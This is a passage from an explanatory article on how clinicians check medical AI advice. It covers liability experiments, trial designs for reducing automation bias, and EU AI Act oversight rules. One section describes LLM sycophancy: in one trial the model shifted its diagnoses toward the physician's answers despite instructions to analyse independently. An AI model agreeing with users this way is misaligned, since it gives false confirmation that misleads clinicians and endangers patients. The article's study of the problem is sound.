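| The radiologist used no AI | Over 56% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

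The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury in every version. Jurors may have had a sensible reason to judge the radiologist more harshly when the AI had flagged a bleed, since a doctor who has been warned has more reason to look again. But a flag is weak evidence if the software raises many false alarms. Jurors who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against the radiologist, which suggests that some jurors who weren't told it had treated the flag as near proof.

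Bernstein explains the effect of error rates by saying that people often think of AI as magic that gets everything right. That explanation fits the jurors who saw the AI disagree with the radiologist, but it fits less well for those who saw both miss the bleed. If these jurors had thought the AI was perfect, its agreement should have excused the radiologist completely, and learning that it makes mistakes should have weakened the excuse. Instead, the share who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third. Perhaps they took the error rate as a sign that some bleeds are hard for anyone to see, or perhaps it was lower than they had expected.

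The percentages don't measure a radiologist's chance of losing a real case, because the participants read a short story and answered alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and have to agree on a verdict. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate settlements partly by guessing what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes can still matter.

### When the doctor follows bad advice

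In Bernstein's flagged cases, the AI was right. Other experiments show how people judge a doctor who follows an AI and harms the patient. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose patient came to harm after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German judges usually rely on a medical expert they appoint, so the physicians' views matter more there than the public's.

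In the story, a hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor either accepts the advice or rejects it and gives the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues found that doctors who rejected a standard recommendation got lower ratings than those who accepted it. Those who rejected it had also departed from standard care, though, which could explain the difference without any regard for the AI. Rearranging the published averages by the dose that the patient received removes this problem:

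| Who judged | Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US public | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German public | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

For the same dose and the same harm, participants always rated the doctor higher if the AI had agreed. The difference was statistically significant for both doses among the US public, for the non-standard dose among German physicians, and for the standard dose among the German public. Among the US public, it was a modest 0.42 points for both doses, about a quarter of the typical spread between individual ratings. On average, participants considered the doctor's decision reasonable in all versions.

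German physicians gave the lowest of their four ratings to a colleague who had overruled the AI to depart from standard care. They rated a non-standard dose that the AI had recommended as highly as a standard one. Medical training therefore doesn't seem to stop people from treating an AI's agreement as a defence.

### Deference, extra tests and better judgement

These experiments suggest that a doctor who is unsure and worried about a lawsuit should usually follow the AI. If the AI is right, nobody is harmed, and if it is wrong, its agreement slightly helps the doctor's defence. A doctor who wrongly overrules the AI has a weaker defence. One who rightly overrules it prevents an injury but gets no credit, because nobody may ever know about it.

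The pressure is greatest when the AI reports an abnormality. Under the earlier rule, the doctor should override the AI if the chance that it is wrong is above $B/(A+B)$. For a flag on a scan, $A$ is the harm from following a false alarm and $B$ is the harm from dismissing a true one. For the patient, both can be large, since a false alarm may lead to a biopsy. But patients seldom sue over a test they turned out not to need, so for a doctor who considers only their own legal risk, $A$ is close to zero. If $A$ were zero, the threshold would be 1, and that doctor would never dismiss a flag.

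The radiologist's review would then only delay the software's positive findings. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, makes the same point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety, discomfort and follow-up tests as a result.

If a radiologist can't tell whether a shadow is cancer, a follow-up scan may be the best way to find out, whatever the AI said. The scan is a problem when the radiologist has good grounds to dismiss the AI's flag but orders it anyway because the flag is on file. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the stored images. A lawyer could use such a record to show that the software had found what the radiologist missed.

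Liability may give the doctor less reason to search when the AI finds nothing. In one comparison, 50% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, and just over 56% did when the radiologist had used no AI. That gap could be due to chance. Still, jurors did not judge the radiologist more harshly when the AI had missed the bleed too, even though patients depend most on the radiologist in those cases.

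This evidence concerns clinicians' incentives, not their behavior. The mock-jury experiments measured how members of the public judge radiologists and did not observe any radiologist at work. Doctors may not know how jurors think, or may ignore it when they are confident. But more than half of breast imaging specialists in one survey reported stress over lawsuits, so it would be surprising if none of them changed how they respond to AI.

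### Credit for looking twice

Bernstein and colleagues later tested whether a radiologist could disagree with an AI more safely. In an experiment published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which makes bleeding worse, and suffered permanent brain damage.

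In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist looked first without the AI and then again with it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked once, and 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had looked twice. This 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the effect is probably real but could be half as large.

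The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but it suggests that reading the scan twice removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

Unlike the other results, this one gives doctors a legal reason to make an effort. But the radiologist who read the scan twice was just as wrong as the one who read it once, so jurors gave credit for the procedure and not for a better result. Such a rule would protect patients only if the procedure catches more errors, and physicians in the heart-sound experiment who answered before seeing the AI's answer did not catch more. In the juror study, only the radiologist who read the scan twice formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so jurors may have cared mainly about the independent opinion rather than the second reading.

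AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would reduce liability if the AI had missed the abnormality. If a second reading became the normal legal standard, a radiologist with too many scans could be liable for skipping it, or could rush the first reading so much that it became a formality.

### Blame and control

Johns Hopkins researchers argued in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that people blame physicians for AI errors because physicians appear to control how the technology is used. They wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" (quoted in Bettelheim). They noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology.

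The word "unduly" is fair when the clinician could not have found the error. The AMA's example is an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to check. Blaming the physician in such a case will not make the next one more careful, because more care would not have helped. The word is less fair when the clinician could see the evidence, as nurse Adam Hart could when he saw the dialysis catheter. If Hart had given the fluid without looking at his patient, he could hardly have blamed the software alone.

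### The AMA's proposed liability shield

In November 2026, the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under the AMA's policy, hospitals, insurers and other organisations that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that a framework the AMA published in October also criticised indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that can make a customer cover a vendor's legal costs.

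The case for protecting doctors from liability is strongest where a hospital orders them to use a tool they did not choose and can't inspect. Developers can also defend themselves by arguing that the doctor makes the final decision. In an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If courts accept such clauses, a company can sell software by promoting its accuracy while doctors are held liable for its mistakes.

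One argument against the shield is that it could leave an injured patient with nobody to sue. *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* describes how this could happen even without a shield. An AI wrongly predicts where a patient's cancer began, and the doctor relies on the prediction without being able to check it. The doctor probably wasn't negligent, so the patient can't win a case against the doctor. The patient could have sued a human pathologist who carelessly made the same mistake. A US shield would raise the same problem if it took effect before developers became liable. Insurance would ensure that the developer could pay, but the patient would still have to prove that the developer was at fault. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, lists proving fault inside an opaque model among the unsettled questions.

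Hilbert also told Axios that US courts are increasingly holding the companies that design, train and deploy AI systems responsible for what those systems do. If that continues, doctors may get much of the protection they want without a special law. The Alabama case runs counter to that trend, so doctors can't count on that protection yet.

Critics could also object that a doctor with no legal risk has less reason to check. On the evidence so far, removing that risk might reduce checking only a little, since liability seems to encourage agreement with AI at least as much as careful checking. The effect would also depend on what "as intended" means. If a tool's instructions require the doctor to examine the patient and confirm the finding, a doctor who accepts the output without doing so has not used the tool as intended and would have no protection. If the phrase covers anyone who follows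 the output for an approved purpose, the law would protect doctors whether or not they check.

The proposal's effect on whether doctors overrule the AI may matter more. As Bettelheim describes it, the shield covers injuries from AI products. A doctor who follows wrong advice could use it, but one who overrules correct advice probably could not, because the injury came from the doctor's decision, not the product. Mock jurors already judge the doctor who overrules correct advice more harshly. Shielding only the doctor who follows wrong advice would make agreeing with the AI even safer for doctors, including when they have good reason to think it is wrong.

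## What makes the clinician's check better or worse

Liability and conscience may change how hard a clinician tries to find errors. Hospitals and developers can also change the task of checking by deciding when the AI's answer appears, what appears with it, and whether it appears at all. Such a change is sure to help patients only if it makes wrong advice easier to tell from right, rather than just making clinicians more suspicious.

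### Whether the AI or the doctor goes first

Everett and colleagues tested whether physicians should answer before or after seeing the AI's analysis in *From tool to teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently and point out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before they answered. The other 43 answered first, using Google and medical reference sites if they wished, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers after reading its reply.

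| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the group that later consulted the AI. Some of that group's improvement may therefore come from looking at the case a second time, which can help even without an AI.

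The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. But Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and this comparison was one of several.

The trial shows which order helps physicians more when the AI is good, but not which order protects patients when it is bad, because the researchers planted no errors and a physician who simply copied the AI would have scored about 87%. Even so, answering first did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. After they consulted the AI, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases but fell in 12.

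The order also changed what the AI wrote. In a comparison of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the physician's answers along with the case, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3% of the time when it had not. The physicians who went first therefore got a less independent second opinion, which may be why it helped them less.

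### Why studies of cognitive forcing disagree

Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which has had mixed results in experiments. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, three forms of cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also made people rely less on correct advice.

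In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found the same among professionals. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists. Those who answered before seeing its findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed an answer afterwards. Those who saw its findings from the start were only slightly more accurate, because they also accepted more of its errors.

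A short calculation shows why the same habit can help in one clinic and do harm in another. Suppose that a doctor and an AI disagree in a share $D$ of cases. Within those cases, the AI is right in a share $a$ and the doctor in a share $h$. The doctor switches to the AI's answer in a share $s_a$ of the cases where the AI is right, and in a share $s_h$ of those where the doctor was right. Compared with working alone, the doctor's accuracy changes by

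$$D(a s_a - h s_h).$$

If forcing makes the doctor more stubborn without making them better at telling who is right, $s_a$ and $s_h$ fall together. The table shows the net number of correct answers gained or lost in 100 disagreements, with invented numbers:

| | Doctor switches half the time | Doctor switches a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI right in 60, doctor right in 30 | +15 | +6 |
| AI right in 20, doctor right in 60 | −20 | −8 |

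With the good AI, the stubborn doctor misses nine correct answers that a more flexible one would have gained, but with the bad AI, the stubborn doctor keeps 12 that the flexible one would have lost. If an experiment measures only how often people accept wrong advice, forcing will look like a success in both rows.

This explains some of the conflict, but not the heart-sound experiment. Once the AI was always wrong, the doctors who answered first would have done better by sticking to their answers, but they gave up correct ones.

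Physicians also readily changed their minds in a trial by Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain, answered four questions, and could revise each answer after consulting GPT-4. Their average score rose from 47% to 65% when the actor was a white man, and from 63% to 80% when the actor was a Black woman.

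Whether people stick to a first answer seems to depend on the task. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial reconsidered one multiple-choice answer at a time, and only 12% had answered the first question correctly. The veterinary radiologists had already assessed 33 findings on each image, and reconsidering them would have taken considerable effort, which Fogliato and colleagues suggest discourages people from revising.

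Personality may matter as well. In *To Trust or to Think*, designs that force people to think about an AI's advice helped more if people enjoyed effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly on participants who disliked effortful thinking. A hospital can't choose its staff for this trait, so it should expect these designs to help some clinicians more than others.

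Having doctors answer first also gives the hospital a record of their unaided judgement. Schlicker and colleagues add that it may help preserve diagnostic skill, but that it takes more time per case.

### A traffic light for advice

A warning could show clinicians which answers to check. General training was not enough in the first trial in Pakistan, where physicians with 20 hours of it still did worse with flawed ChatGPT advice than with correct advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same team's later trial of a warning. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations.

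In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, one group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations, as is usual. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and coloured light for each recommendation. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The rating was the average confidence of three LLMs in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them also supplied the advice. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

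Such a light can turn red for correct advice, which may lead to a false override, or fail to turn red for wrong advice, which can reassure the doctor. The 7.6-point average doesn't show how doctors behaved in either case.

Suppose that a doctor corrects 40% of an AI's errors without a light. With the light, the same doctor corrects 70% of the errors marked red, but only 10% of the others, because the colour is reassuring. If the light turns red for a share $x$ of errors, the doctor's correction rate is

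$$0.7x + 0.1(1-x).$$

This is above 40% only if $x$ is more than one half, so a light that misses most of the errors would protect patients less than having no light.

The planted errors in the trial may have been unusually easy for the light to catch. GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes that people had inserted into its advice, and it might never have made those mistakes itself. In a clinic, it would be rating its own mistakes, and a model that recommends a wrong diagnosis will often rate that diagnosis highly afterwards. The other two models would help only where they don't make the same mistake.

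Red lights would also be less reliable in a clinic. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. In an experiment where half of the advice is wrong, nine out of ten red lights are justified. If only 5% is wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 45 justified red lights and 95 false alarms, so a doctor who checks after every red light will find nothing wrong about two thirds of the time. The benefit of the lights could then wear off, as the benefit of the software's alerts seemed to within a day in the Montreal colonoscopy study.

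The physicians saw both kinds of information, so the trial doesn't show whether the general accuracy figure helped. In the heart-sound experiment, such a figure may even have done harm.

### When the AI stays silent

A system could also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, an approach researchers call selective prediction. Developers usually test it by simulation, assuming that when the system gives no advice, clinicians will decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians.

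The clinicians treated patients from real case records who had acute respiratory failure, meaning that their lungs could not keep up with the body's needs. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can each cause it, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI's prediction was wrong for some of these conditions. One group saw the wrong predictions, and the other instead saw a message that the model "defers to you". Clinicians in the second group had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message to mean neither yes nor no.

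| For conditions the AI got wrong | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed the treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got the treatment but did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions from clinicians eliminated almost all of the unnecessary treatment those predictions had caused, but undertreatment was as common as when clinicians saw them.

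Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Another possibility is that the predictions still on the screen drew their attention. If the software reports that heart failure is likely and gives no prediction for pneumonia, the doctor has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may not look for a second one.

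In respiratory failure, missing a treatment can be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one. Suppose that half of the patients in the table have the condition, and that a missed treatment does five times the harm of a needless one. If a needless treatment counts as one unit of harm, the total per 100 decisions is about 98 units without AI, 130 when clinicians see the wrong prediction, and 126 when it is withheld. Withholding the wrong predictions would then remove only about an eighth of the harm they add, although it recovers 5 of the 12 lost points of accuracy.

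The experiment also gave selective prediction an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. The researchers knew the right diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real system can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so some wrong ones would still reach the clinician. On the other hand, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may account for some of the later errors.

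Clinicians may be able to learn what it means when the AI withholds a prediction. Among the 78 who had used decision-support tools at work, accuracy recovered fully when the AI withheld its wrong predictions, and undertreatment was only 2 points above its level without AI. Among the 181 who hadn't used such tools, it was 13 points above. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study wasn't designed to compare these groups. Requiring clinicians to record a decision on each condition the AI leaves open might be a simpler safeguard, though this experiment did not test whether that reduces undertreatment.

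### When an explanation makes checking easier

Many proposals for safer clinical AI call for systems that explain their output, on the theory that clinicians can then spot faulty reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that systematically biased AI in that experiment lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and that image-based explanations did not significantly protect them.

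Explanations of this kind usually highlight the part of an image that most influenced the model. A doctor who sees a coloured patch over the lower left lung knows which area that was, but still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia, just as they would without the patch.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* proposes that people check an answer if the check seems worth the effort, so an explanation should help only if it makes checking easier. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people that support this. Explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

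An AI might recommend half the usual dose of a drug "because the patient's kidney function is 28". The doctor can check that number against the laboratory results in a few seconds, much faster than working out the dose. One physician in Everett and colleagues' trial caught an error in this way. The AI had written that the patient had a fever, but the case gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), which does not count as a fever.

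Explanations are much less useful against errors of omission, because the doctor still has to search the whole scan to check an explanation such as "no suspicious mass is visible." *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations may therefore help clinicians least when they most need help checking the AI.

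An explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations written by an LLM made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier work that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

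### Step-by-step reasons and lists of diagnoses

The format of an AI's explanation may matter more than whether it gives one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's single best answer with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

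| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

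Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the list but not with a single answer, since radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with detailed reasoning as with almost none. Some of the gain probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step, and some from radiologists accepting its correct answers more readily.

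The researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy in a statistical model, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage was no longer significant. That comparison leaves out many cases, so it could have missed a real effect. The safest reading is that step-by-step reasoning did no harm here and may have helped, mostly when GPT-4 was right.

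The poor result for lists is more surprising, because doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists choose from it and stop thinking about what it leaves out.

Critical care doctors also did badly with lists in the experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 228 US physicians sepsis cases in which the right amounts of fluid and blood pressure drugs were hard to judge. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. The researchers thought less prescriptive advice might make physicians think for themselves, so they compared a single recommendation with a set of options to consider and a set to avoid.

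| Advice | Physicians chose the best treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No group with AI differed significantly from physicians without it, but physicians shown one recommendation did significantly better than those shown options to avoid. They also did far better than the AI's recommendations alone. They adopted the exact recommendation about as often when it was poor as when it was good, so they weren't simply rejecting bad advice. But when it was poor, they more often chose a treatment one step away, such as slightly less fluid, and these adjusted plans were much more likely to be the best ones.

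Clinicians can adjust an AI's advice instead of accepting or rejecting it, which Sivaraman and colleagues call adapting the advice. This suits decisions about amounts, where a doctor who thinks a dose is somewhat too high can lower it, but a diagnosis usually has no halfway point. Adjusting can still leave an error, as it did for some pathologists who moved only partway towards the AI's wrong estimate.

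Some physicians said the AI had made them think harder. One felt "like someone else was watching over me", which resembles the sense of accountability associated with more careful checking among pilots. Only seven participants made comments of this kind, but five had seen the single recommendation. Several who saw options to consider complained that the alternatives contradicted each other, and they may have put their effort into interpreting the software. The cases were hard and the AI performed poorly on them, so a list of options might work better with easier cases or a better model.

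### How sure the AI sounds

An LLM can word the same diagnosis as a certainty or as a possibility. *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulator for testing how psychologists work with AI, notes that assertive or cautious wording affects how often clinicians override the AI's advice. With LLMs in particular, fluent, assured text may convey more confidence than the answer deserves. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

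An AI's stated confidence helps clinicians only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The doctor in the earlier example should override the AI if the chance that it is wrong is above one in six. If the AI gives an answer with 95% confidence and the doctor has no other evidence, the doctor should accept it. But if such answers are actually right only 80% of the time, the doctor should have overridden it or at least looked for more evidence.

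An AI's apparent certainty can also make the clinician more certain. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's. Some who changed the category said the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The paper calls this possible "passive reassurance", because a resident can become surer without looking at the image again.

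### When the AI agrees with the doctor

An AI that repeats a doctor's own idea may offer no evidence for it. Suppose that a doctor's diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right. An independent AI would suggest the same diagnosis 85% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. If the AI agrees, the chance that the doctor is right rises to

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.85}{0.70 \times 0.85 + 0.30 \times 0.10} \approx 95\%.$$

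Now suppose that the AI has seen the doctor's answer and tends to go along with it, agreeing 95% of the time when the doctor is right and 60% of the time when the doctor is wrong. Its agreement then raises the chance that the doctor is right only to about 79%. The doctor can't tell this agreement from that of an AI that hadn't seen the answer, because the words on the screen are the same. These numbers are invented, but Everett and colleagues' comparison suggests that an AI's answers can shift a good deal towards the doctor's.

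They link this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with or flatter users. Developers train many models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

Agreement of this kind can do harm even if it changes nobody's mind. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study of "false confirmation", in which a pathologist wrongly estimated the share of tumour cells and an AI's matching estimate reinforced the error. Studies that count only how often people abandon correct answers will miss this harm, because the pathologist's answer was wrong from the start.

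Time pressure weakened false confirmation in that study. Rosbach and colleagues, however, found that when pathologists received misleading estimates from an AI, time pressure did not make them give up correct judgements more often, but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Telling a model to avoid bias does not seem to be enough to prevent it. Redelmeier (2025) tested a GPT model on ten medical cases designed to provoke human-like errors of reasoning, with and without a warning about them. With the warning, the model's answers were 50% longer and discussed bias more than 100 times as often, but its overall bias fell by only 6.9%. A doctor could easily mistake the longer answers for more careful ones.

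A more dependable fix is to hide the doctor's answer from the model until the model has given its own. The software could collect the two answers separately and then show where they differ. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors pasted in their answers along with the case, and the only safeguard was an instruction to analyze the case independently, which the model did not always follow.

### Showing what would prove the advice wrong

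AI advice could also include the findings that would count against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates remedies that help people understand an AI system from those that get them to weigh the evidence themselves. The second group includes "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against several possible answers and leaves the choice to the person.

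Everett and colleagues' system did something similar, listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The researchers did not test this feature separately, so it is unclear whether it contributed to the physicians' higher scores.

Telling clinicians when a recommended treatment could be dangerous should help, because it can make a check quick. The sepsis alert in Nevada led to a standard order for fluids. If the order had included a warning that a large volume of fluid could be dangerous for a patient on dialysis, anyone in the room could have looked for a catheter. Adam Hart noticed the catheter without being told, but a less experienced nurse might not have known that it mattered.

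The model that gives the advice would usually also write the list of findings against it, so it could miss the same thing in both. The list of findings might also seem complete, like the list of five diagnoses. If it mentioned heart failure but not dialysis, a nurse who checked for heart failure and found none might start the drip with more confidence than before.

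## What regulators require and what hospitals must add

A hospital's records can show that a clinician signed off on every AI recommendation, but not whether the clinician would have caught a wrong one. Signing off is formal review, but review is effective only if the clinician would probably have changed the advice had it been wrong. When the advice is right, as it usually is, formal and effective review leave the same record. The Cigna doctors who reportedly signed denials in bulk were reviewing claims only formally.

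*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns that a nominal human check can satisfy procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) goes further and describes human oversight of medical AI as mostly "symbolic reassurance". In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary, but patients can't tell whether the review they get is substantive or nominal.

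### Four conditions for effective review

In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a 2026 commentary in npj Digital Medicine, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out what effective review needs. Duke Health's *Comment*, published by the programme behind the commentary, lists four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. Sebin and Karaman Sebin call the second condition "cognitive space", which is broader than time because a doctor with ten free minutes may still be too tired or distracted to think clearly.

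When an AI tool flags a benign thyroid cyst as probable cancer, the endocrinologist has to recognise a cyst to judge the flag, and should also know how often the tool wrongly flags cysts. They then need enough time and attention to look at the nodule again while other patients wait.

Authority means that the doctor can decide against a biopsy. A hospital may formally grant this authority but make it harder to use, for example through the extra paperwork that Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe.

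Finally, the override has to change what happens to the patient. If the software has already requested a biopsy and the doctor only closes the alert, the request may stay in the queue and the patient may have the biopsy anyway. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a better arrangement for prostate scans, in which staff can override the software and send the case straight to a radiologist.

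A failure in any one of the four can leave the patient unprotected. Suppose that, when the thyroid tool is wrong, the doctor has the necessary knowledge in 70% of cases, the mental room in 60% and the authority in 90%, and that 95% of overrides take effect. If these are independent, review protects

$$0.70 \times 0.60 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 36\%$$

of the patients. Raising mental room from 60% to 90% would increase this to 54%, but perfecting authority would increase it only to 40%. The numbers are invented, but a hospital that responds to every failure with another training course is probably working on the first figure when the second may be the problem.

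### The European Union's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, many AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, count as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

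Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that developers will treat the duty as a duty to notify users, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. Such a paragraph would probably achieve little, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier want authorities to demand measures that reduce the bias. They also warn that a developer could comply by casting doubt on the system's outputs, which would lead clinicians to override correct advice more often and harm hospitals and patients.

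Hospitals, not developers, control several causes of automation bias, such as workload. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The article does not mention time, and it leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. A regulator could argue that a doctor with 36 seconds per message lacks the necessary support, but a hospital could reply that staffing is its own decision.

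Article 14 of the Act normally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces at a distance, before an organisation acts on it. The article has no such rule for a cancer diagnosis.

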